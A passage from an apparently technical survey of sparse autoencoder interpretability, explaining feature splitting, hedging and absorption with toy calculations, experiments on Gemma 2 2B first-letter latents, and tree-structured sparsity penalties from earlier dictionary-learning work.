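Chanin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that splitting is not necessarily a problem, because the pieces are easy to identify and separate features for uppercase and lowercase "L" may be useful. The base64 example supports this view, because the split revealed that the model distinguishes encoded text from other base64 strings, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

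The argument against splitting is that it leaves the broad concept without its own latent. By 2025 Chanin and two co-authors were using a benchmark that penalizes even interpretable splits, on the grounds that a dictionary should be able to represent general concepts. Splitting also distorts tests of individual latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measures how strongly each latent's decoder direction takes part in a model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. If a concept's direction is spread over several latents, each has only a share of the effect and can fall below a fixed threshold that a single latent would have passed.

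The disagreement seems to depend on whether anyone can find all the pieces a concept splits into. This is easy for a letter of the alphabet. When nobody can list a concept's kinds in advance, finding the pieces with a k-sparse probe requires labelled examples, which one could use to train an ordinary linear probe directly. Splitting therefore does little harm to someone exploring a model, but it removes much of a dictionary's advantage for someone who wants a ready-made detector.

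### Too few latents: feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a smaller dictionary does not give clean broad latents, even though it has no room for narrow ones. In feature hedging, when a feature has no latent of its own, the latents for correlated features mix in part of it.

The simplest case has one latent and two features. Let the parent's direction be (1, 0) and the child's (0, 1), both with strength 1. The parent is present alone on 30% of inputs, giving the activation vector (1, 0). Both are present on 10%, giving (1, 1). The other inputs are zero. The encoder and decoder share one direction u of length one, so the latent fires with strength u·x and adds (u·x)u to the reconstruction. The squared errors for two choices of u are:

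| Direction of the latent | Error, parent alone | Error, both present | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the pure parent | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| (0.96, 0.28), with some child | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.07 |

A latent that points only along the parent direction reconstructs the input exactly when the parent is alone, but misses the child completely when both are present. Tilting the latent towards the child adds a small error on the common parent-only inputs and removes more than half the error on the rare inputs with both. Some tilt always reduces the overall squared error, because a small tilt of size ε adds about ε² to the error where the parent is alone but removes about 2ε where both are present.

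With these probabilities, the best direction contains about 0.3 parts child to one part parent. If the parent is alone on 10% of inputs and both are present on 30%, it contains about 0.85 parts child to one part parent. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both sets of probabilities and found the minimum between the two features each time. Adding an L1 penalty didn't move it. The tilted latent fires on the same inputs as the pure one, so the L0 is the same.

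In this nested case the latent still fires on every instance of the parent, but its strength also depends on the child (0.96 without it, 1.24 with it). If the features are merely correlated, the child can occur without the parent, and the tilted latent then fires at 0.28. An alarm triggered by any activation above zero would give a false positive. A high L1 penalty prevented this mixing when the correlation was weak enough. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent took on a negative amount of the other feature, and no penalty helped.

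In hedging, the parent's latent includes the child's direction in both its encoder and its decoder, with the same sign. In absorption, the child has its own latent, and the parent's decoder direction does not include the child's. The parent's encoder row, however, contains a negative amount of the child's direction, which turns the parent's latent off when the child is present. Widening the dictionary to give the child its own latent ends the hedging but makes absorption possible. A second latent solved the problem completely only when the features were correlated but not nested.

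Dorrell reaches a similar result for dictionaries of any width. If the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the optimal dog latent includes some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Setting L0 too low can also cause mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data in which two of five features were present on average, and trained dictionaries with an L0 of 1.8. Four latents mixed in a fifth feature, positively when the features were positively correlated and negatively when they were negatively correlated. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix them.

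### Hedging in language models

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same data. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder direction should lose the part that a new latent now represents. They therefore measured how far the old directions moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted how far they moved along random directions.

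In dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below. It fell as width grew but never reached zero. L0 and the choice of layer affected it far less than width did. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of inputs. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty showed less hedging than those trained with BatchTopK, possibly because the penalty discourages positive mixing.

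In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to fire on links to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The existing latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking such files. Since "rel" can link other things too, the old latent looks like a parent that had included some of its most common child. This could also be called a split, because a broad latent lost part of what it represented when a narrower one was added. The measure doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions, and perhaps they can't be distinguished, because a broad latent in a small dictionary may always be the parent plus a weighted average of its children.

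### When it is cheaper to code only the parent

Concepts can also merge, however many latents there are, because training penalizes each latent that fires. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that studied concept lattices) calculates when this happens. The parent's latent then represents everything, and the children have no latents of their own. The paper calls this "absorption", but that term usually means the reverse, where a child's latent takes over the parent's direction, so "parent-only coding" is a clearer name.

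Take a parent direction v and children v + αr₁, v + αr₂ and so on, where all the refinements r have length one and are perpendicular to v and to each other. The number α is the size of what distinguishes a child from its parent. If k children are present at once, the activation vector is k times v plus α times the sum of their refinements. With a penalty of λ for each latent that fires, the costs are:

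```
child coding (one latent per child):    error 0    + penalty λk
parent-only coding (one latent for v):  error α²k  + penalty λ

parent-only coding is cheaper when  λ > α²k / (k − 1)
```

For two active children the threshold is 2α², and for four it is 1.33α². With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.4:

| Active children | Threshold for λ | Cost of child coding | Cost of parent-only coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
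| 4 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

A shared latent reduces the number of active latents more when more children are present together. When only one child is present, parent-only coding is never better than child coding, because both activate one latent and only the child's latent is exact. This limits how far the result applies, since many children exclude each other, as with a word that can name a dog or a cat but seldom both.

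In this setting, using one latent for the parent and others for the refinements, as one would want from a hierarchy, never gives the lowest loss of the three arrangements. When λ is low enough for it to beat parent-only coding, child coding has an even lower loss.

Zhang and colleagues first compared the two coding options on artificial data, for 30 combinations of family size and α. The switch to parent-only coding came within about 5% of the predicted point every time. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, since the formula compares the same two options. Trained TopK dictionaries are a better test, and they switched about where predicted in 12 of 16 cases. The four failures all had the largest family size, 16, and kept a parent latent alongside latents for refinements.

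The evidence from a real model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 WordNet noun families in Pythia-160m. They preregistered the prediction that members of families with higher thresholds would share the same strongest latent less often. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41. They attributed this to their measure, which depends heavily on family size, and designed another that compares how well the dictionary's decoder directions match the parent and the children. On new families, this measure gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce them.

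Those correlations are sizeable, but Zhang and colleagues chose the new measure after the first had failed, and used a different version at each layer. The formula also needs a penalty λ, which TopK dictionaries don't have, and a count of active children, which the original test replaced with family size. They also argue that hedging doesn't explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they examined are closely aligned, with a median cosine of 0.94. This check can't rule out hedging, because hedging produces close alignment.

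## Absorption: a broad concept with its narrow cases missing

A dictionary can have a latent for "dog" and another for "animal" and still have no latent that fires on all animals. The "animal" latent may fire on cats, horses and unspecified animals but not on dogs, while the "dog" latent's direction includes the animal direction. Chanin and colleagues called this effect "feature absorption" in their 2024 work on first letters, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They trace absorption to the pressure for sparsity, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction error.

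### Why absorption lowers the loss

Take a parent feature f1 and a child feature f2, with perpendicular directions of length one. Each has strength 1 when present. The input is f1 + f2 with probability p11, f1 alone with probability p10, and zero otherwise. The child never occurs alone. Chanin and colleagues consider two ReLU latents without biases, and let a number δ between 0 and 1 set the degree of absorption:

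```
                 encoder row     decoder column
parent latent    f1 − δ·f2       f1
child latent     f2              f2 + δ·f1
```

At δ = 0, each latent stands for exactly one feature. As δ grows, the child's column takes on more of the parent's direction, and the parent's encoder row subtracts a matching amount when the child is present.

On the input f1, the parent's latent has activation 1 and the child's has 0, so the decoder returns f1. On f1 + f2, the parent's latent has activation 1 − δ and the child's has 1, and the decoder returns

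```
(1 − δ)·f1 + (f2 + δ·f1) = f1 + f2
```

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. But the activations on this input now add up to 2 − δ instead of 2, so the expected L1 cost is

```
p11·(2 − δ) + p10
```

This falls at a constant rate of p11 as δ rises to its minimum at δ = 1, where the parent's latent is zero on f1 + f2 and so fires only when the parent is present without the child. Raising δ above 1 doesn't help, because ReLU keeps the parent's latent at zero while the child's column adds too much of f1.

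The parent's latent keeps perfect precision, but its recall drops to p10 / (p10 + p11). If dogs make up a fifth of all mentions of animals, recall falls to 80% when the dictionary absorbs them. If three other species are equally common and the dictionary absorbs them too, recall falls to 20%, even though every passage on which the "animal" latent fires is still about an animal.

### The same calculation with unit-length directions

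The child's column in this proof has length √(1 + δ²), which is 1.41 at full absorption. Since training normally fixes column lengths at one, part of the saving comes from a loophole that real dictionaries close. To remove it, shrink the child's column to length one and increase its activation to compensate. The L1 cost on f1 + f2 is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²):

| δ | Parent's latent | Child's latent | L1 cost | Latents firing |
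|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

The penalty falls by 0.59 instead of 1, but it still keeps falling until absorption is complete. No other dictionary with columns of length one can achieve a lower penalty on this data, because the activations that rebuild a vector must add up to at least the vector's length, just as a detour can't be shorter than the straight line. That minimum is 1 for f1 and 1.41 for f1 + f2, and full absorption reaches both. Allowing some reconstruction error doesn't change this, since the best approximation of any input under the penalty still lies along the input's direction.

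A penalty on the number of active latents gives the same answer, since only full absorption brings that number down from 2 to 1.

Dorrell reaches the conclusion without assuming perpendicular features or fixed strengths. The proof uses a rescaled version of the child latent's activation, with its mean subtracted and the result divided by the size of its most negative value. In any optimal L1 dictionary, minus the cosine between the parent and child decoder directions must lie within the range of this rescaled activation on inputs where the parent latent is off. If the child latent fires only when the parent latent does, its activation is zero on all those inputs, and the rescaled value is always −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the two latents would have to point the same way.

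Absorption removes the conflict because the child's latent then fires while the parent's is off, and the range is wide again. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one narrow category is "none of the other narrow categories". The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it applies to ideal activations rather than to those a particular encoder can compute.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* derives merging and splitting from the objective alone, but attributes absorption to the order of learning as well, because latents selected earlier change what remains to be explained. The two accounts seem compatible, since the loss can favour absorption in general while the course of training determines which children are absorbed.

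### A toy dictionary with four features

Chanin and colleagues checked that training produces this solution. They used four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and trained a four-latent dictionary, with an L1 penalty, on 100 million activation vectors. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four.

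They then made one of the rare features occur only with the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the rare feature's decoder direction became a mixture of the two features' directions. The two unrelated features kept clean latents. By the unit-length calculation, absorption reduces the pair's expected L1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.27. This small reduction was enough to make the common feature's latent miss a fifth of that feature's occurrences.

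Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. In a second toy example with 12 features, a BatchTopK dictionary with an average of two active latents per input also absorbed the parent. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all inputs. Inputs therefore contained an average of 2.14 features, slightly above the limit of two active latents. Absorbing the parent reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. The test therefore slightly favours absorption, since a faithful dictionary could not have represented every feature within that limit.

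Chanin and colleagues suggest that one could detect absorption from a mismatch between the parent's encoder row and its decoder column, but note that a mismatch can have other causes. Ordinary overlap between features is one. In the earlier example of French text about a dog, the French latent's encoder row also differed from its decoder column, and that difference produced the correct reading. Forcing rows and columns to be equal rules out the absorbing solution and prevents absorption in toy models, but it makes reconstruction somewhat worse once features overlap.

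### Partial absorption

Features in a language model presumably vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary slightly around 1, its latent no longer switched off every time the child was present:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
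| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. The numbers fit the proof with δ at about 0.78. When the child is present, the parent's latent activates at the parent's strength minus 0.78, or at zero if that would be negative. The child's latent has only one activation and can't record two strengths that vary separately, so the parent's latent makes up the difference. Because the parent's latent can only add the parent's direction, not subtract it, δ stays towards the lower end of the parent's usual strengths.

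By the same formula, a stronger child weakens the parent's latent further, so small differences in strength can determine whether that latent fires. In the last row of the table, the parent is only a quarter weaker than usual, and its latent is off.

Absorption can also happen when nesting is imperfect. In another version, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The parent's latent had an activation of 1.00 when the parent was alone and 0.67 when the child was also present. Absorption is less favorable here because the child's latent wrongly adds some of the parent's direction whenever the child occurs alone. A stronger sparsity penalty makes absorption more favorable and can switch the parent's latent off completely when both are present.

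### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

First letters suit a test on a real model because the nesting is true by definition. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word.

In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the linear probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT".

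Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it contributes about as much of the S direction.

To test whether the model uses that contribution, Chanin and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. They added the dictionary's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the dictionary alone didn't change the output. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5.

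That result alone doesn't show which part of latent 1085 matters, since its direction presumably also encodes the meaning of "short". So they removed everything in the latent except its component along the probe's direction. This had no significant effect, so the model must have been getting the first letter from the small S component they left in place.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by setting the correct letter's latent to zero and activating the latent for a different letter. In the best dictionaries, for layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the answer switched completely for some words and didn't change at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting latent 6510 to zero has no effect on a word whose S comes from another latent, but the experiment doesn't show that absorption was the cause in each case.

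### Counting absorbed cases

"Short" is a single, clear example. To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate:

1. Find the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe. If the letter has split into uppercase and lowercase latents, both count as main latents.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
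3. For each word, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. It can be lower than the share of words that the main latents miss, because a miss counts as absorption only if it passes step 4. Suppose the probe correctly finds 1,000 words that start with S, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those pass step 4. The absorption rate is then 6%, and the other 90 misses have no explanation yet.

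Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at examples. They say that any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, or any required lead between 0.5 and 3, would work about as well. The cosine condition is weak by itself, since about one random direction in nine would pass it in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space. Chanin and colleagues use it mainly to avoid running the slower removal test on irrelevant latents, so the required lead mostly determines which latents count as absorbing. Most of the absorbing latents they found had a cosine similarity between 0.05 and 0.15.

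The rate probably understates the problem. It leaves out words whose first letter is spread over several absorbing latents, as well as partial absorption, because it only counts cases where the main latents are completely off. The measurement also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, attention has moved the letter information to the position where the model will give its answer, so removing latents at the original word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues describe a looser version that measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes, with no removal test. That version would work at every layer and could include partial absorption, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the absorbed direction.

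### What makes it more common

Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The derivation predicts both effects. Only a child with its own latent can absorb its parent, and a wider dictionary has latents for more children. At a lower L0, the sparsity penalty for each active latent is larger, so switching one off reduces the loss more.

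Absorption varied greatly between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. A dictionary with little absorption for one letter could have a lot for another, so the average rate is a poor guide to absorption of any particular concept.

Chanin and colleagues also trained L1 dictionaries for the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK dictionaries for Llama. These showed absorption too. The Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU, so absorption occurs under all three common ways of enforcing sparsity. The team found it in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested, although only a few of these did not use JumpReLU.

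Adjusting the width or L0 therefore reduces absorption without removing it, and creates other problems. First-letter latents in high-L0 dictionaries tended to have low precision, and narrow dictionaries are more prone to hedging.

### Beyond spelling

However, Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only for first letters, and spelling is an unusual case. Unlike deception, spelling has parent concepts that are very common, child concepts that are often single words, and a fixed first letter for each word.

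The derivation assumes that the child feature nearly always occurs with its parent and that the dictionary has a latent for the child. It doesn't depend on what the features mean. Absorption also occurs in features defined by meaning. For example, a latent for female words stopped firing on the name "Lily". But measuring the absorption rate requires a probe for the parent, which requires labelled examples, so the metric can't be used to search for absorption in concepts that nobody has labelled.

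One way around this is to look for pairs of latents that have similar effects on later layers but never fire on the same token. Latents 6510 and 1085 should form such a pair, since both represent that a word starts with S. This search has not worked well on Gemma Scope dictionaries. It returned unrelated pairs, pairs that did fire together once someone wrote a suitable sentence, and pairs of single-word latents. For example, latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects and never fire on the same token, but neither is the parent of the other. Pairs that looked like real absorption had similarity scores at both the high and low ends of the scale.

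Other results are consistent with absorption but don't rule out other explanations. In the work on concept lattices, latents for weekdays were often not nested inside the latent for "time". Absorption would produce this pattern, but so would a "time" latent that never covered weekdays properly. The broadest evidence is that Dorrell found no strict parent-child pairs in a GPT-2 small dictionary. This result doesn't depend on anyone's choice of concepts, but ordinary splitting would also leave no such pairs.

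Dorrell's further tests suggest that the training objective is responsible for the absence of nested pairs. When the same dictionary was applied to activation vectors from other layers, nested pairs appeared, and their number grew with the layer's distance from the one used in training. They also appeared on code. One latent that responds to stray spaces in ordinary prose fired on all indented code, including everywhere that a latent for nested indentation fired. So latents can nest, but they did so only on data the dictionary had not been optimised for.

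It is reasonable to expect absorption in concepts defined by meaning, such as deception, but none of these results measure its rate there, and the figures for first letters can't be used to estimate it.

### Whether training reaches the predicted optimum

The calculations above concern the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. One open problem in Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) is to find the exact conditions under which every optimal dictionary recovers the true directions, and those under which it merges features that occur together. Classical theorems guarantee that dictionary learning finds the true directions if the inputs combine features in sufficiently varied ways, but features in a language model occur together too systematically for those theorems to apply.

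The research agenda that accompanies Levine's article contains a proof of which dictionary is optimal for two nested features. Plascencia (2026) reports the result in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The optimal dictionary has one direction on the parent and one on the normalised sum of parent and child, which is full absorption, as in the unit-length calculation.

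The agenda also specifies an experiment with many features, and Plascencia carried out part of it. The data contained 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. In a chosen fraction of the pairs, one feature could occur only with the other. Plascencia trained 200 dictionaries, 20 for each of ten combinations of nesting, L1 penalty and width, and defined the two expected outcomes in advance:

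- **Recovery:** every true feature has its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.
- **Merging:** some latent's direction is almost exactly a mixture of two features and is not close to either one alone.

Neither happened in any of the 200 dictionaries. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The share of latents that were active was also far too high, at 10 to 28 times the share of active features in the data. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase.

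Doubling the training length at the best of the settings with 256 latents didn't help; the typical cosine similarity moved from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more dictionaries with a faster and more common procedure that updates on small batches, covering all 165 combinations in the specification. Again there were no recoveries and no merges. A third of these dictionaries had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features, but the rest had enough. The best combination matched 4.6% of the features on average.

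### Why the results differ

| | Four-feature toy | Two-feature proof | Plascencia's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 4, perpendicular | 2 | 256, overlapping in 64 dimensions |
| Average number present | 0.4 | – | 4 to 8, depending on nesting |
| Strength when present | fixed at 1 | – | between 1 and 2 |
| Activations | from a trained encoder | best possible for each input | from a trained encoder |
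| Outcome | absorption | absorption | neither recovery nor merging |

Plascencia cautions that the proof assumes the best possible activations for each input, while a sparse autoencoder has to compute them with one linear step and a ReLU. So the dictionaries may have come close to the best loss available to them and still differ from what the proof predicts. The number of features, the finite sample or the path of training could also explain the difference, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

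This result is weak evidence against absorption in particular, because the dictionaries failed just as badly with no nested pairs. A latent that matches no feature can't be a parent's latent that fails to fire on the child's inputs. The comparison between levels of nesting also can't separate any effect of nesting from an effect of rarity, because making a pair nested reduced the child's frequency from 1 in 32 inputs to 1 in 1,024.

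The definition of a merge is also strict enough to miss partial absorption. If the features were perpendicular, a child's latent would need a δ of about 0.48 before its direction was far enough from the pure child to count as a merge. With strengths between 1 and 2, the parent is sometimes only half as strong as the child, so δ can't exceed 0.5 without making some reconstructions worse. A dictionary with clear partial absorption could easily have counted as neither a recovery nor a merge.

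The experiment does undermine the inference from "the optimal dictionary absorbs" to "trained dictionaries absorb". That inference needs evidence from trained dictionaries, and there is some for first letters. For most letters, Chanin and colleagues found one or two latents that matched the probe far better than all the others, so those dictionaries were not in a diffuse phase for spelling. No comparable check is possible for a concept without labels, and Plascencia's results show that a low reconstruction error is not a substitute.

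## Sparsity penalties shaped like a tree

Absorption lowers an L1 penalty because a parent's latent adds as much to the penalty when its child is also firing as when it fires alone. If the parent added little once its child had fired, absorption would barely lower the penalty.

Penalties of this kind are older than dictionaries for language models. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, used one to learn dictionaries of image patches and of topics in documents. They arranged the dictionary's entries in a tree and let an input use an entry only if it also used all the entry's ancestors. Wavelets describe an image at coarser and finer scales, and the zerotree model similarly assumes that if a coarse wavelet coefficient is zero, so are all the finer ones below it. Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic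 Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity*, credit Zhao and colleagues with introducing the penalty in statistics.

### One group for each latent

The penalty needs a tree whose nodes are the latents. (These dictionaries have no encoder, so a latent here is just a direction with an activation.) Each latent gets a group that contains itself and all its descendants. The tree norm is the weighted sum of the sizes of these groups:

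```
Ω(z) = sum over latents j of  w_j · ‖z restricted to j and its descendants‖
```

The size of a group is either its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) or its largest entry. λΩ(z) replaces the L1 penalty in the training loss.

Suppose "dog" and "cat" sit under "animal", and "labrador" sits under "dog". With ordinary lengths and all weights equal to one, the norm is

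```
Ω = |labrador| + |cat| + √(dog² + labrador²)
    + √(animal² + dog² + labrador² + cat²)
```

If "dog" has an activation of 1 and "animal" is off, the last term is 1. Turning "animal" on at 0.1 raises the term only to 1.005, whereas an L1 penalty would rise by 0.1. The added penalty grows with the square of the "animal" activation, while the improvement in reconstruction grows in proportion to the activation. A small enough amount of "animal" therefore always lowers the total loss, provided that its direction helps the reconstruction at all.

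The parent's activation is then zero only when its whole group, including every descendant, is zero, except on inputs where the parent's direction happens to make no difference to the reconstruction.

### Shrinking from the leaves to the root

To find the code for one input, Jenatton and colleagues repeat two steps. They first adjust the activations to reduce the reconstruction error, which gives a list of scores u. They then replace u with the list v that minimises

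```
½‖u − v‖² + λΩ(v)
```

This second step is called the proximal operator of the penalty. For L1 it is simple: move every score towards zero by λ, and stop at zero. The groups in a tree overlap, which usually rules out such a direct formula. But Jenatton and colleagues proved that a single pass gives the exact answer if it treats each group after all the groups inside it. For ordinary lengths, the operation on each group g is

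```
v_g ← max(0, 1 − λ·w_g / ‖v_g‖) · v_g
```

Here is the pass for the four animal latents, with λ = 0.65 and all weights equal to one:

| | Animal | Dog | Labrador | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 0.50 | 1.85 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After the labrador and cat groups | 0.50 | 1.85 | 0 | 0 |
| After the dog group | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| After the animal group | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain L1, for comparison | 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |

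The scores for "Labrador" and "cat" are below 0.65, so they become zero. The dog group then has length 1.85 and shrinks to 1.20. The animal group has length √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3, so the last step halves every score in it. L1 would have cut the "animal" score to zero, but here it stays nonzero because the "dog" score keeps the animal group's length above 0.65.

The penalty also shrinks "dog" twice, once in its own group and once in its parent's. A latent three levels down that fires alone adds three times its activation to the penalty, so deep latents are penalized more heavily than shallow ones.

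When the penalty uses ordinary lengths, the number of operations in a pass is proportional to the number of latents. When it uses largest entries, the number of operations grows with the number of latents times the depth of the tree, which was at most five in these experiments. On one processor core, a pass over 262,144 coefficients took about 0.013 seconds with ordinary lengths and 0.02 seconds with largest entries. The unstructured methods were seven or eight times faster.

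### Image patches and documents

Jenatton and colleagues learned dictionaries by alternating between the codes and the directions. One test used 100,000 patches of 8 × 8 pixels from natural photographs. They trained on half of the patches, deleted a share of the pixels in the others, and reconstructed the missing pixels from the remaining ones. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100:

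| Pixels missing | Flat dictionary | Tree dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3 | 18.6 |
| 70% | 36.7 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 72.1 | 65.9 |

The tree reduced the error by about 4% when half the pixels were missing and by about 9% when 90% were missing, as one would expect if the tree supplies information that the input lacks. With 90% missing, all 13 of the depth-three trees tested beat flat dictionaries of the same size. The learned entries near the root tended to be smooth patterns, and those near the leaves had fine detail.

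The benefit was harder to see on text. A tree of 13 topics, learned from 1,714 papers presented at the NIPS machine-learning conference between 1988 and 1999, had common function words at its root and subfields such as neuroscience and learning theory below. Tree and flat dictionaries performed similarly when their topics were used to classify posts as coming from a newsgroup on atheism or one on religion. A classifier using all 13,312 words did better than either, with 90.9% accuracy.

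The root made up of function words shows that the top of a learned tree need not hold a broad concept. An entry used to encode every input will capture whatever all the inputs share, which may not be a concept anyone wants to detect. The GPT-2 latent that looked like the parent of almost everything, because it fired on a fifth of all tokens, had the same problem.

### What the norm does to absorption

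The comparison below applies the norm of Jenatton and colleagues, with every weight equal to one, to the earlier unit-length calculation for a parent feature f1 and a child feature f2. It does not come from their paper, which is not about absorption.

On the input f1 + f2, separate latents each had an activation of 1, while the fully absorbed dictionary used only one latent along the joint direction, at 1.41. Suppose the joint latent sits below the parent in the tree. The tree norm is then √2 + 1 = 2.41 for separate latents and √2 + √2 = 2.83 for the absorbed one:

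| Arrangement | L1 | Tree norm, ordinary lengths | Tree norm, largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 2.00 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| Partly absorbed, parent at 0.69 | 1.74 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| Fully absorbed, joint latent below the parent | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Fully absorbed, joint latent at its own root | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

All four arrangements have a penalty of 1 on the input f1, so the comparison depends only on the input with both features. L1 favours full absorption, but the tree norm penalizes it more than separate latents as long as the joint latent stays below the parent. This holds for any strengths and any positive weights, because under full absorption the child's own group includes the parent's share as well.

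The penalty can still favour partial absorption. Suppose it measures each group of latents by its Euclidean length, and the child latent sits below the parent in the tree. The penalty is then lowest when the child's direction tilts partly towards the parent's, which lowers the parent's activation from 1 to 0.69. An alarm on the parent that responds to any activation would still go off, but one with a threshold might not. Measuring each group by its largest entry removes this incentive when the parent is no stronger than the child. The incentive returns if the parent has strength 2 and the child strength 1, because lowering the parent's activation to 1.25 reduces the penalty from 3, its value with separate latents, to 2.5.

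The last row shows the most serious problem. A group's size is never smaller than the activation of the latent at its top, so the tree norm is never lower than L1, which is never lower than the length of the vector. A joint latent at its own root reaches that minimum, so no other arrangement has a lower penalty. The penalty discourages absorption only if the tree has no free root for the joint latent.

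Even when the tree has a single root, an inverted hierarchy can have a lower penalty than the correct one. With the joint latent at the root and the f1 latent below it, the penalty is 1.41 for the input f1 + f2 and 2 for the input f1. With separate latents in the correct order, the penalties are 2.41 and 1. The inverted tree therefore has the lower average penalty when the child concept f2 is present in more than half of the inputs that contain its parent f1. If most deception in the training data were lying, the penalty could be lower with a latent for lying at the root and one for "deception without lying" beneath it.

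The norm still offers some protection after a dictionary has absorbed the parent. One example is the fully absorbed dictionary with the joint latent below the parent, where the error is half the squared distance and λ is 0.1. The best L1 code for f1 + f2 leaves the parent off, while the best code under the tree norm with ordinary lengths sets it to about 0.24, because shrinking the joint latent leaves an error that the parent can reduce with little added penalty. This benefit requires solving for the code of each input.

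### A fixed tree with one parent per child

The number of roots matters so much because someone has to choose the tree before training. Jenatton and colleagues tried 21 shapes for the image patches and picked the best on separate validation data. They acknowledge that dictionary learning has no way to choose the tree's shape itself. But they argue that the shape only fixes the positions and training decides which entry goes where, so the entries adapt to the tree.

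That argument is plausible for image patches, where it matters little whether a coarse pattern has two refinements or three. The number matters more for concepts, and nobody knows how many kinds of deception, for example, a model represents. If every position in the tree has room for two children, a parent with 20 kinds leaves 18 of them to go elsewhere, possibly to roots of their own, where absorption incurs the smallest penalty.

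The tree also gives each child only one parent. The proof that one pass is enough requires any two groups to be either nested or disjoint. If phishing belonged to both deception and cybercrime, their groups would share phishing without either containing the other. The single pass from leaves to root would then no longer give the exact answer, though Mairal and colleagues review ways to optimise such a penalty.

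### Searching down a known hierarchy

If a hierarchy of concepts already exists, one can build the dictionary from it. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, do this for CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They average the vectors of each class's images to get a vector for the class, then average children to get a vector for each parent. Each dictionary entry is a child's vector minus its parent's. A cat is then a sum along a path:

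```
cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)
```

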